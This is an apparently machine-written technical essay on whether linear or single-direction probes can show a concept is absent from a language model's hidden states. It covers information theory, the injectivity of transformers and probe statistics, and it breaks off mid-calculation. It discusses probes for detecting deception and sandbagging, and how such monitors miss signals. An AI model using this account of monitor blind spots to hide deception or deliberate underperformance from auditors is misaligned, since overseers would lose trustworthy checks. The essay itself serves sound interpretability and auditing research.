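# Whether a single-direction probe can show that a concept is absent from a model's hidden states

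## What a probe reads and what it leaves out

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers freeze the network, run labelled examples through it, record the numbers it computes along the way, and train the probe to predict the labels from those numbers. If the probe predicts well on examples held back from its training, the numbers contain information about the property. If the probe does no better than guessing, whether the network lacks that information is harder to tell, and the answer depends on the kind of probe. This matters most in high-stakes cases, such as when people want to show that a model is not deceiving its user or no longer holds a fact somebody tried to delete. The most common kind of probe reduces thousands of numbers to one before it classifies anything.

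### Hidden states, labels and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe the hidden state as a running sum, because each layer computes something from it and adds the result back.

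Suppose we want to test whether a model's hidden states, each made up of 4,096 numbers, encode whether a text is about a medical topic. We label "The nurse checked the drip" 1 and "The striker missed the penalty" 0. For a probe, these labels are the whole definition of the concept. Whoever writes them decides whether an article on hospital budgets counts as medical, and such choices can determine the result. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a disc was black or white scored 62–75%, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A researcher who tested only for colour could easily have underestimated how much information about the board the model encoded.

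Write the hidden state as h = (h₁, …, h₄₀₉₆), a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a unit vector w in that space: 4,096 weights whose squares add up to 1. Projecting the hidden state onto it gives one number,

r = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆.

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, r is one coordinate. A single-direction probe classifies the text as medical if r is above a threshold.

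Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which studied image recognition. At each layer they fitted a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where h holds the layer's features, W and b are learned weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In large networks they first reduced the number of features by taking a random subset or by pooling. They kept the fitting from altering the network, and compared the probes to thermometers. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is a single weighted sum w·h + b. So a linear probe for a yes/no concept reads one direction, however many features h contains.

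In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, state the general claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a representation space. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of this claim (all features that a network uses are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. If the strong version were true, a well-fitted linear probe would miss little, but a concept can also be encoded in the hidden state in a form that no linear probe can detect.

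### Concepts spread over many coordinates

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished local representations, which use one element for each entity, from distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element helps represent many entities. In a local scheme, a single coordinate, say 812, could be high for medical texts and low for everything else. In a distributed scheme, medical texts shift thousands of coordinates slightly. Coordinate 812 also shifts with the formality of the prose, the tense of the verb and much else. The medical shift is small compared with all the others, so you can learn almost nothing about the topic from that coordinate alone. The small shifts add up only when a probe weighs many coordinates together.

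Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case of this in real language models. They searched for neurons (the units inside a layer, just after its non-linear step) that respond to 21 compound words such as "social security". Many single neurons seemed to detect their phrase almost perfectly on a narrow test that compared the full phrase with texts containing only one of its words. On a wide range of text, neurons of this kind fired for many unrelated phrases. One fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". But the sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

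There is even less reason to expect a concept to match a single coordinate of the hidden state than a single neuron. Each neuron applies a non-linear function, which somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons. The hidden state has no such function, and rotating all its axes and adjusting the weights to fit would not change what the model computes. Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish distributed representation from superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Even without superposition, a concept can be spread over every coordinate because its direction does not run along an axis, and this is enough to make a probe of one coordinate fail.

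### Preset directions and fitted linear probes

A preset direction is chosen before the test. It may be a single coordinate, a probe trained on other data, or the first principal component, which is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, whatever their labels. A fitted linear probe is a linear classifier whose 4,096 weights are all trained on the labels at hand. Both output one number per text, w·h. If a preset direction fails, the result applies only to that direction. Fitting searches over all directions, so a fitted probe's failure means the search found none that works, at least as far as the data and training allowed.

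The literature calls both kinds of probe "single-direction", but their results can differ greatly. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 models of four sizes on answers produced under honest and deceptive instructions. The measure is AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar comparison for another kind of preset direction, a deception probe trained on one dataset and applied to others.

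| Source | Test | Preset direction | AUC, preset | AUC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Gemma 3 1B | first principal component | 0.609 | 0.999 |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 4B | first principal component | 0.661 | 0.998 |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 12B | first principal component | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 27B | first principal component | 0.672 | 1.000 |
| *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* | insider trading, "Confirm" | probe from other data | 0.874 | 0.936 |
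| *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* | insider trading, "Report" | probe from other data | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* | sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | probe from other data | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The fitted probes in the last three rows could use only the 100 leading principal components, so a probe of the whole hidden state might score higher. The sandbagging row still illustrates the mistake to avoid. An auditor with only the transferred probe would have seen 0.606 and might have reported that sandbagging and honest effort are hardly distinguishable in the model's hidden states, although they are distinguishable along another direction.

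The low scores of the first principal component show that deception is not the largest source of variation in the hidden states. Kumar takes them as decisive evidence against a single-direction account of deception, but this doesn't follow. The paper defines that account as the existence of some unit vector w for which the probability of deception is a logistic function of w·h + b, and the fitted probe that scored 0.998 or better has this form. Kumar's other test gives strong evidence against the broader claim that one direction works for every kind of deception. In the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.147 on a benchmark of answers that contradict the model's own beliefs.

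*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compares "one direction" with a "full 1024-D probe" for separating reasoning tasks from factual questions, using the 1,024-dimensional hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B. Both reach an AUC of 1.000, and Nabi concludes that the other 1,023 dimensions add essentially nothing. But the full probe also scores each hidden state by projecting it onto a single weight vector, so using that vector as the direction had to give the same ranking. It is more informative that a simpler direction, the mean hidden state of one class minus the mean of the other, matches the full probe, because this direction uses the labels but treats each coordinate separately.

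Nabi's second experiment shows how a fitted direction becomes a preset one when the model changes. It compares the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning. A new probe fitted to the later version still scored 1.00, but its direction had an average cosine of 0.445 with the old one, an angle of about 64 degrees. Anyone still using the old direction as a monitor would be testing the new model with a direction fitted to the earlier version.

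*Refit the Probe* (2026) adds to the confusion by using "single-direction" for removing the direction of a fitted probe, and describes that direction as "one linear decoder among many". Readers therefore need to know how an author chose w to interpret any claim about single directions.

### Information that a reading can lose

Mutual information gives a way to talk about what a hidden state carries without naming any probe. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, puts it in words as the degree to which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept C and a hidden state h,

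I(C; h) = H(C) − H(C | h),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(C | h) is the average uncertainty left once h is known. For a yes/no concept the result lies between 0 and 1 bit. Alain and Bengio use the example of a lion in a photograph: lion or no lion is at most one bit, however many pixels the picture has.

Suppose half the texts are medical, so that H(C) = 1 bit. If the hidden state always determined the label, the mutual information I(C; h) would be 1 bit. If the hidden state allowed only 90% certainty about each label, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits and the mutual information 0.53 bits. It is 0 only if the hidden state and the label are independent, which is what "the concept is absent" ought to mean in its strongest sense. Mutual information is hard to estimate when the hidden state has thousands of dimensions.

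A probe's reading r is a function of h, and processing cannot create information about the label. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(C; r) ≤ I(C; h).

A positive value on the left forces a positive value on the right. A zero on the left forces nothing.

Alain and Bengio's experiments show that a probe can fail even when the information it is meant to detect is present. They probed ResNet-50, an image network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, after pooling each channel of a layer into a single number. The probe at the input therefore read just three numbers per picture, one for each colour. It was wrong 99% of the time, hardly better than picking a class at random. At the deepest block they probed, where pooling left 2,048 numbers, the error had fallen to 31%. The network computes its deep layers from the picture, so they can't contain more information about the class than the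 full picture does. The information the later layers used was therefore already in the input, but pooling had discarded nearly all the detail before the probe read it.

### Two coordinates, and then 4,096

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first, h₁, is +1 for medical texts and −1 for the rest. The second, h₂, follows the same normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for both kinds of text. A probe with the preset direction w = (0, 1) reads only h₂, so it gives the same reading, 0.3, for the states (+1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3), though one text is medical and the other isn't. Over many texts, the AUC is 0.5 and I(C; r) is 0 bits, while I(C; h) is 1 bit. More texts would only bring the measured AUC closer to 0.5. A linear probe fitted to a few examples would find w = (1, 0) and reach an AUC of 1.

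Tilting the preset direction slightly towards the concept, to w = (0.1, 0.995), raises the AUC to about 0.56. With a small test set, a researcher could easily mistake that for chance.

In a 4,096-dimensional hidden state h, adding any vector v perpendicular to the probe direction w leaves the reading unchanged, because w·v = 0 and so w·(h + v) = w·h. These perpendicular vectors fill 4,095 dimensions. A fitted linear probe misses changes in just as many dimensions, but training has turned its w towards whatever linear trace of the concept the data show. A preset direction chosen at random lacks this advantage. Its cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so it picks up less than 2% of a shift along that direction, even if the shift would be easy to detect with a probe pointing the same way.

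*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general result about interpretability probes as a corollary. Let φ(s) be the model's representation of an input s, and p(φ(s)) the probe's reading. If p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂), since a function cannot give two outputs for one input. The converse fails if p gives the same value for two different representations that the model can produce. Equal readings then leave open whether the model separates the inputs. Further analysis of the readings cannot settle this, because a lemma in the same paper shows that anything computed from an observation is constant across all inputs that give the same observation. Absence is provable only if the probe loses no information about the representation, as would happen if all the model's states lay on a single line along the probe's direction w.

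The corollary concerns pairs of inputs, but probe experiments compare groups. Because activations are real-valued, a projection almost never gives two different hidden states exactly the same reading. An auditor is more likely to find two groups of texts whose readings overlap completely, and the data-processing inequality applies to that case. Mahran similarly notes that features in superposition are separated only up to interference, which is a matter of degree.

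If a probe gives different readings for two hidden states, the states differ, but not necessarily in the concept the probe is named for. In Nabi's first data set, prompt length alone distinguished mathematics problems from trivia questions with an AUC of 0.994. A "medical" probe might likewise be measuring the length of the text.

A failed probe could be evidence that a concept is absent without proving it. Yetman calls such a failure "poor evidence for the absence" of information, comparing it to a child's failure to follow a trail of clues, which doesn't show that an adult would fail too. But Yetman also holds that if many different probes all fail, the evidence for absence becomes strong, though it could still be overturned. That seems right if the probes had a real chance of success. The failure of a preset direction adds very little to this evidence, because most directions would fail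 even on a concept that is clearly present.

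## Saying exactly what is claimed to be absent

The statement "the medical topic is absent from the hidden states" could mean at least four things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. As before, C is the label and h is the hidden state at one layer and one token position.

| Claim | Content | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction claim | The projection w·h onto one given direction does not separate the labels. | A difference between the labels along w |
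| Linear claim | No linear probe separates them. | One direction that works |
| Family claim | No probe of a stated family, trained with a stated budget, beats guessing. | One such probe that works |
| Independence claim | I(C; h) = 0 | Any statistical dependence, even one that nobody could compute |

If the hidden state and the label are independent, no probe can predict the label better than chance, so the independence claim implies the other three. The family claim implies the linear claim only if the family includes linear probes and training finds the good ones. For example, a large neural network that overfits 200 examples can fail where a linear probe succeeds.

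None of these implications holds in reverse. Suppose the coordinate h₁ is 0 for every non-medical text and is equally likely to be +1 or −1 for a medical one, while nothing else in the state depends on the topic. A medical text is then as likely to score below the others as above them, so every direction has an AUC of 0.5. Yet squaring h₁ gives the label exactly. Something similar happens in real models. Lee and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and colleagues, who looked for a linear map from a subject's hidden state to that of the related object. Such a map captured the relation between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives, though the models had learned both relations well.

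A fifth claim, that the model does not *use* the concept, doesn't belong on the same scale. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation forms (a probe can read the concept from the state) from whether the model uses it (changing the state changes the output to match). A probe cannot show whether the model uses the concept, because it doesn't test the output. That takes an intervention, such as removing a direction and observing what the model does. Only the independence claim would rule out the model using this state for the concept, because later layers cannot extract information that the state doesn't contain. The linear claim would not rule this out, because later layers can compute squares and other non-linear functions.

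### What a claim has to name

Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should fix a model, a location in it, a distribution of inputs, a labelling function y, a loss ℓ and a tolerance ε. The concept is linearly represented if some W and b satisfy

E[ℓ(Wh + b, y)] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the input distribution. It is tempting to define absence as the negation of this, but the negation is far too weak. If the loss is the error rate and ε is 0.05, a concept that the best linear probe reads correctly 94% of the time counts as "not linearly represented". An absence claim needs a threshold of its own, set from the side of chance. With balanced labels, it should state that every linear probe has an error rate of at least 0.5 − δ, where δ is the smallest effect that matters to the auditor. Many concepts will fall between the two thresholds, neither represented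 in the sense of the definition nor absent.

The loss used to score the probe also matters, because "no linear probe does better than chance" can be true by one common measure and false by another. In the example with h₁, every direction has an AUC of 0.5. But with balanced labels, a probe that calls a text medical whenever h₁ is above 0.5 is right 75% of the time, since it identifies half the medical texts and mislabels none of the others.

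The other items on the list can change a result just as easily. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one, so a claim about one distribution of inputs is weak evidence about another. In studies they survey, sentiment probes work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the final layers. A usable version of the linear claim might therefore read: "At layer 20 of this model, at the last token of news articles of 100 to 300 words, with the topic assigned by two annotators, no linear probe reaches an AUC above 0.55."

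### Signals spread over token positions

The token position in that sentence is easy to overlook. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it, using prompts with five worked examples followed by a query. Their probe computed the mean hidden state for each task and assigned each new state to the task with the nearest mean. At the last token of the examples, it identified the task 100% of the time. At the first token of the query, it scored 62.5%, 83.3% and 75% at layers 4, 12 and 20, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

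Cheng and Zhang then tried to switch the model's task. They replaced the state at the last example token in a prompt for one task with the mean state from prompts for another. The model never performed the new task, whichever of the 28 layers they changed. Replacing the state at the first query token also failed. Overwriting the last example token with zeros or noise at layer 14 left the model's accuracy at 100%. But when they replaced the states at all the example tokens at once, at layer 8, a model prompted to repeat words wrote them in capitals, and a model prompted to write words in capitals repeated them unchanged. For the best pair of tasks, the switch worked in 96% of 50 trials.

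The likely explanation is that the prompt leaves copies of the task signal at many positions, so the model can still use the others when one is damaged. An auditor who changed a single position and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the task. Each of these copies is easy to read alone, but a signal could also be spread over many positions, too weak to read at any one token and clear only from, say, fifty together. Cheng and Zhang did not find such a case, but a probe of one position could not rule it out.

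The 96% is also far above the average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs of tasks, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer fell to zero between two versions of the capitals task that differed only in a final full stop. The swapped states may therefore carry the format of the answer more than the task. If so, the probe labelled "task" may also detect format.

### Different prompts leave different hidden states

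The independence claim runs into a mathematical obstacle. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models, almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states at the last token. Write r(s; θ) for the final-layer state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. With probability one over the random starting weights,

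s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

A function with this property is called injective. Nikolaou and colleagues begin their proof by writing the squared distance between two different prompts' states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series, because the parts of the network are real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. A single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and they construct one by making an attention head copy the first token at which the prompts differ to the last position. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state. Because there are only finitely many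 prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision is still zero after training for any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside a set of zero volume it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without, such as the set of weights that produce collisions.

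They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had last-token states closer than 10⁻⁶. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. At each position in order, their algorithm runs the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, so it needs the states at every position of a layer. The last state alone determines the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for the full set of states, treating the existence of a single right answer as settled and the computation as the hard part.

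Now suppose that the text of the prompt fixes the label, as it does for "is this text medical?" under a fixed labelling rule. The last-token state determines the prompt and the prompt determines the label, so H(C | h) = 0 and

I(C; h) = H(C).

With balanced labels, this is the full 1 bit, so we can show without an experiment that the independence claim is false. The theorem also applies before any training, so a network with random weights "contains" the medical topic as fully as a trained one. Containing a concept in this sense can't be what anybody means by a model representing it.

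### Where the theorem stops

The theorem treats weights and hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the analysis to every layer and identified practices it doesn't cover, including clipping weights or gradients, training at low precision, and using the activation function ReLU, which has a kink at zero. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number with activations rounded to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit weights. The two results are compatible because activations can still differ when only the weights are rounded.

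Position also affects whether the independence claim holds, because in a decoder-only model the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the first medical word is the fortieth and the first 39 words are equally likely in both kinds of text, the state at word 10 has zero mutual information with the topic. The claim can also hold for labels that the prompt leaves open, such as the result of an experimenter's coin toss that the prompt doesn't mention.

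Knowledge held in the weights is a more important gap. In discussing a German data-protection authority's view that a model's weights are not personal data, Nikolaou and colleagues say that their result concerns the states a model computes from a prompt, not the training data behind its weights. Suppose a developer has tried to delete the names of chief executives from a model. When a prompt names a company, the prompt fixes the right answer, so the mutual information between the answer and the last-token state is at its maximum whether or not the weights ever held the name. A probe could identify the company from the state and supply the name from its own training. Mutual information computed over prompts therefore can't show whether the weights still hold the name.

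Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the reason is not missing information. This is right for any information the prompt determines, within the theorem's assumptions. A failed probe must then indicate something else, and to show that a concept is absent, an auditor needs a quantity that can be zero.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one by limiting who does the reading. Let V be a family of probes, each of which takes a hidden state and returns probabilities for the label. The uncertainty that remains for the best probe in the family is

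H_V(C | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[h](C)],

where f[h](C) is the probability the probe f gives to the true label, and inf is the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. H_V(C | ∅) is the same quantity for probes that see no hidden state and must give every text the same probabilities. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → C) = H_V(C | ∅) − H_V(C | h).

Xu and colleagues require that every probe in the family V can be replaced by one that ignores its input, so the result is never negative. The result is zero if h and C are independent, and it equals the mutual information if V contains every possible function.

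Suppose half the texts are medical. For each text, the best linear probe assigns 80% probability to one label, and that label is right 80% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the linear usable information is 0.28 bits. A neural network that assigns 95% probability to one label and is right 95% of the time gets 0.71 bits from the same states. The mutual information is 1 bit by the theorem above. All three figures are correct, so a report that gives one of them without naming the family is incomplete.

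Usable information can grow from layer to layer, but mutual information cannot. Xu and colleagues explain this with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader without that power gets almost nothing from it until someone else decrypts it. A network's layers can make information usable to a probe in the same way. In the example where h₁ is ±1 for medical texts and 0 for the rest, logistic regression extracts 0 bits from h₁, because it can do no better than assign every text a probability of one half. If the next layer computes h₁², logistic regression can extract the full bit from that layer. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating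 any.

The information that a linear probe can read can also shrink from one layer to the next. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much linear probes could read about grammar in ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word vectors. The first layer gave 0.99 bits more usable information about the grammatical relation between words than the word vectors did, and the second gave 0.81 bits more. When the probe also received the original word vector alongside each state, the figures were 1.00 and 0.87, so part of the drop came from the model discarding facts about the word itself. An auditor who probed only the last layer of a deeper model could find no linearly readable trace of a concept that was easy to read a few layers earlier.

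The definition uses the best probe in the family, but training may not find that probe, so the family claim has to include a budget. Part-of-speech experiments in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) show how far trained probes can fall short. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. In Turkish, they estimated that 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained given its hidden state in the language model BERT, but only 0.23 bits given a fixed vector for the word alone. They assume that each hidden state is unique and therefore determines the word, in which case the true uncertainty cannot be higher given the hidden state than given the word's vector. They attribute the result to limited training data.

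### The strongest probe or a simple one

The same paper started a dispute about which family to choose. Pimentel and colleagues want the best-performing probe available, however complex. If a probe q has average loss H_q(C | h), then

I(C; h) ≥ H(C) − H_q(C | h).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the hidden states and the concept, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. A simple probe that fails gives a bound of zero, which is consistent with any amount of mutual information. This is a serious objection to an auditor stopping at a linear probe after a null result.

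*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the case for restricting probes. A strong probe may learn the task from its training labels and use the hidden state only to identify the word, so its success reveals little about the model. Control tasks, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the same inputs with random labels, measure how much a probe can learn in this way. Even so, Hewitt and Liang found that neural-network probes were the most accurate at predicting which word governs which, and concluded that their simpler probes could not extract some information about sentence structure.

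Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, because the two are the same in information-theoretic terms. But their framework also makes it pointless to search for syntax in BERT's hidden states, since they show that the states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. Hewitt and colleagues accept the proof but don't think probes should measure mutual information. If every sentence were given its own arbitrary serial number, that number would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's states do, though BERT's states are more useful. This seems a decisive objection. Pimentel and colleagues partly concede the point, suggesting that future work should define ease of extraction, and they name the theory of Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt.

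Later work brought the two sides closer. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the dichotomy is valid after all, and that the two sides' methods for selecting probes have the same error up to irrelevant terms. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, recommend reporting accuracy at each level of probe complexity. They abandoned choosing by accuracy alone because it reveals only facts about the sentence, and they rejected choosing by simplicity alone because it ranks a code with one coordinate per word above BERT.

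Most of this argument was about positive results, where a strong probe can succeed by doing work the model didn't do. That worry doesn't apply to a null result, so a well-trained strong probe that finds nothing is better evidence of absence than a linear probe that finds nothing. How strong the probe needs to be depends on who or what might use the concept. If the concern is that someone will steal stored hidden states and extract private facts, the probe family should include the best attack that person could carry out. If the question is whether the model's own later layers can use the concept, the family should be able to compute at least what those layers can, and a linear probe can compute much less.

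## Measuring one dimension, one direction or all dimensions together

After stating the claim, an auditor must decide what to measure. The simplest option is to test each coordinate of the hidden state separately for a difference between medical and non-medical texts. Another is to combine all the coordinates into one direction, so that small differences add up. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hidden states.

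### The signal along a direction

Let Δ be the mean hidden state of the medical texts minus the mean of the others. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within classes. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates among texts with the same label, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The univariate signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of coordinate j is the squared difference between the class means divided by the variance within classes, Δⱼ²/Σⱼⱼ. Along a direction w, the class means differ by w·Δ and the variance within each class is wᵀΣw, so

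SNR(w) = (w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Suppose the readings in each class follow a normal distribution. Take one medical and one non-medical text at random. The difference between their readings is also normal, with mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of the two readings add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive. If we choose the sign of w so that medical texts score higher on average,

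AUC(w) = Φ(w·Δ / √(2wᵀΣw)) = Φ(√(SNR(w)/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula reproduces the AUC of 0.56 for the tilted direction (0.1, 0.995) in the earlier two-coordinate example.

To find the best direction, rescale the space so that the noise has the same size in every direction. With u = Σ^½w and v = Σ^(−½)Δ, we have w·Δ = u·v and wᵀΣw = u·u. Therefore

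SNR(w) = (u·v)² / (u·u) = |v|² cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between u and v. This is largest when u and v are parallel, which happens when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. The maximum is

s² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ,

and the best AUC that any direction can reach is Φ(s/√2). The separation s is the distance between the class means in noise units, also known as the Mahalanobis distance. A separation of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98.

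Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use this result to study probes for social bias. For sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", they estimated separations of about 8 to 40 in language models. At s = 8, the AUC already differs from 1 by less than one part in 100 million, so an auditor cannot tell from a perfect score whether the separation is 8 or 40. They also use the formula to check its own assumptions. If a probe's measured AUC falls short of Φ(s/√2) by more than sampling error, at least one assumption is wrong.

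The best direction is optimal among all classifiers, including nonlinear ones, if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. The log of the ratio of the two classes' densities at h is then ΔᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant, because the quadratic terms cancel. No classifier can do better than ranking texts by this ratio, and the best direction gives the same ranking.

If the two covariances differ, those terms remain and a nonlinear probe can do better. Σ⁻¹Δ is still the best direction for a linear probe of normally distributed classes if Σ is the average of the two covariances. But s is 0 when the class means are equal, as in the earlier example where squaring h₁ gave the label.

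### A small shift in every coordinate

Suppose the 4,096 coordinates are independent, each has a variance of 1 within classes, and each is higher by 0.05 on average for medical texts. One coordinate has an SNR of 0.0025 and an AUC of Φ(0.05/√2) = 0.514. Because the coordinates are independent, their SNRs add up:

s² = 4,096 × 0.0025 = 10.24,

so s = 3.2, and the best direction, which weighs every coordinate equally, has an AUC of 0.988. The medical topic is almost perfectly readable from the whole state and almost unreadable from any coordinate.

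A preset direction keeps a fraction of the separation equal to its cosine with the best direction. A random direction typically keeps only about 3.2/64 = 0.05, no more than a single coordinate does. A direction 64 degrees from the best one, the average drift that Nabi measured after further training, would reach an AUC of 0.84 here. A probe trained before the further training may therefore still work if the separation is large enough.

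Suppose the auditor has 500 texts of each kind and tests every coordinate for a difference in means. The standard error of a difference is √(2/500) = 0.063, so each coordinate's test statistic is about 0.05/0.063 = 0.8 on average. A statistic of 2 would be significant at the 5% level in a single test, but with 4,096 tests, about 205 coordinates would pass by chance even if the topic had no effect. The usual correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required statistic to about 4.4. Each coordinate has about a 1 in 5,900 chance of reaching that value. With 4,096 coordinates, the auditor therefore has about an even chance of finding nothing, although a probe of the whole state could have an AUC of 0.988.

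### Learning the direction from examples

The figure of 0.988 is for the best direction, which an auditor has to estimate. A simple estimate is the difference between the two sample means, Δ̂. A probe that uses this direction is called a mean-difference probe, and it is a good choice in this example because the coordinates are independent and equally noisy.

With n texts per class, each of the 4,096 weights contains an error with variance 2/n. The errors hardly change Δ̂·Δ, which stays close to s². They do increase the squared length of Δ̂, on average to s² + 2 × 4,096/n, and the extra length adds noise to the readings of new texts. The separation that the probe achieves on new texts is therefore about

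s² / √(s² + 8,192/n).

With 500 texts per class, this is 10.24/√26.6 = 1.98, which gives an AUC of 0.92. With 50 per class, it falls to 0.78 and the AUC falls to 0.71. The hidden states carry the same information in both cases, so the lower score comes entirely from the auditor's less precise estimate of the direction.

A better learning method can't always avoid this loss. Hai and Li prove that for any method, there are cases where its error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions that the relevant hidden states occupy.

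Estimating s itself from the training texts leads to the opposite mistake. With 500 texts per class and no difference between the topics, the squared length of Δ̂ would still average 8,192/500 = 16.4. Treating this as s² gives a separation of 4.0 and a predicted AUC of 0.998 for an absent concept. Hai and Li remove this inflation by cross-fitting, which uses different examples for different parts of the calculation. In our example, we could estimate Δ from each half of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates. Their errors are independent, so the product averages s², or 0 when the class means are the same.

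### Noise that coordinates share

Independent coordinates make the arithmetic easy, but real coordinates share noise, which can make a concept far easier or far harder to read than their separate SNRs suggest. Consider a hidden state with two coordinates:

h₁ = m + z and h₂ = z + e.

Here m is 1 for medical texts and 0 for others, and z and e are random disturbances with standard deviations of 10 and 0.25. z might reflect how formal the prose is, which is unrelated to the topic in these texts.

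The coordinate h₁ has an SNR of 1/100 and an AUC of 0.53. The coordinate h₂ has an SNR of exactly zero, because its distribution is the same for both kinds of text. A researcher who screened coordinates one at a time would discard it first. Yet

h₁ − h₂ = m − e,

so subtracting h₂ removes the large disturbance and leaves a difference of 1 against noise of 0.25. The separation is 4 and the AUC is 0.998. The formula finds the same solution:

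Σ = [[100, 100], [100, 100.0625]], Δ = (1, 0), Σ⁻¹Δ = (16.01, −16).

The weights on h₁ and h₂ are nearly equal and opposite. Although h₂ alone contains no information about the topic, it contributes a great deal to the probe because it measures the noise in h₁. A mean-difference probe has the direction Δ = (1, 0), so it uses only h₁ and stays at 0.53 however many texts we give it.

Shared noise can also hide a concept. Go back to the 4,096 coordinates with shifts of 0.05, and suppose that each text also adds one random amount, with standard deviation 0.05, to all of its coordinates at once. The correlation between any two coordinates is then only 0.0025. With 1,000 texts the standard error of a correlation is about 0.03, so nobody would notice it by checking pairs. The SNRs of the coordinates hardly change and still add up to 10.2. But the separation becomes

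s² = 10.24 / (1 + 10.24) = 0.91,

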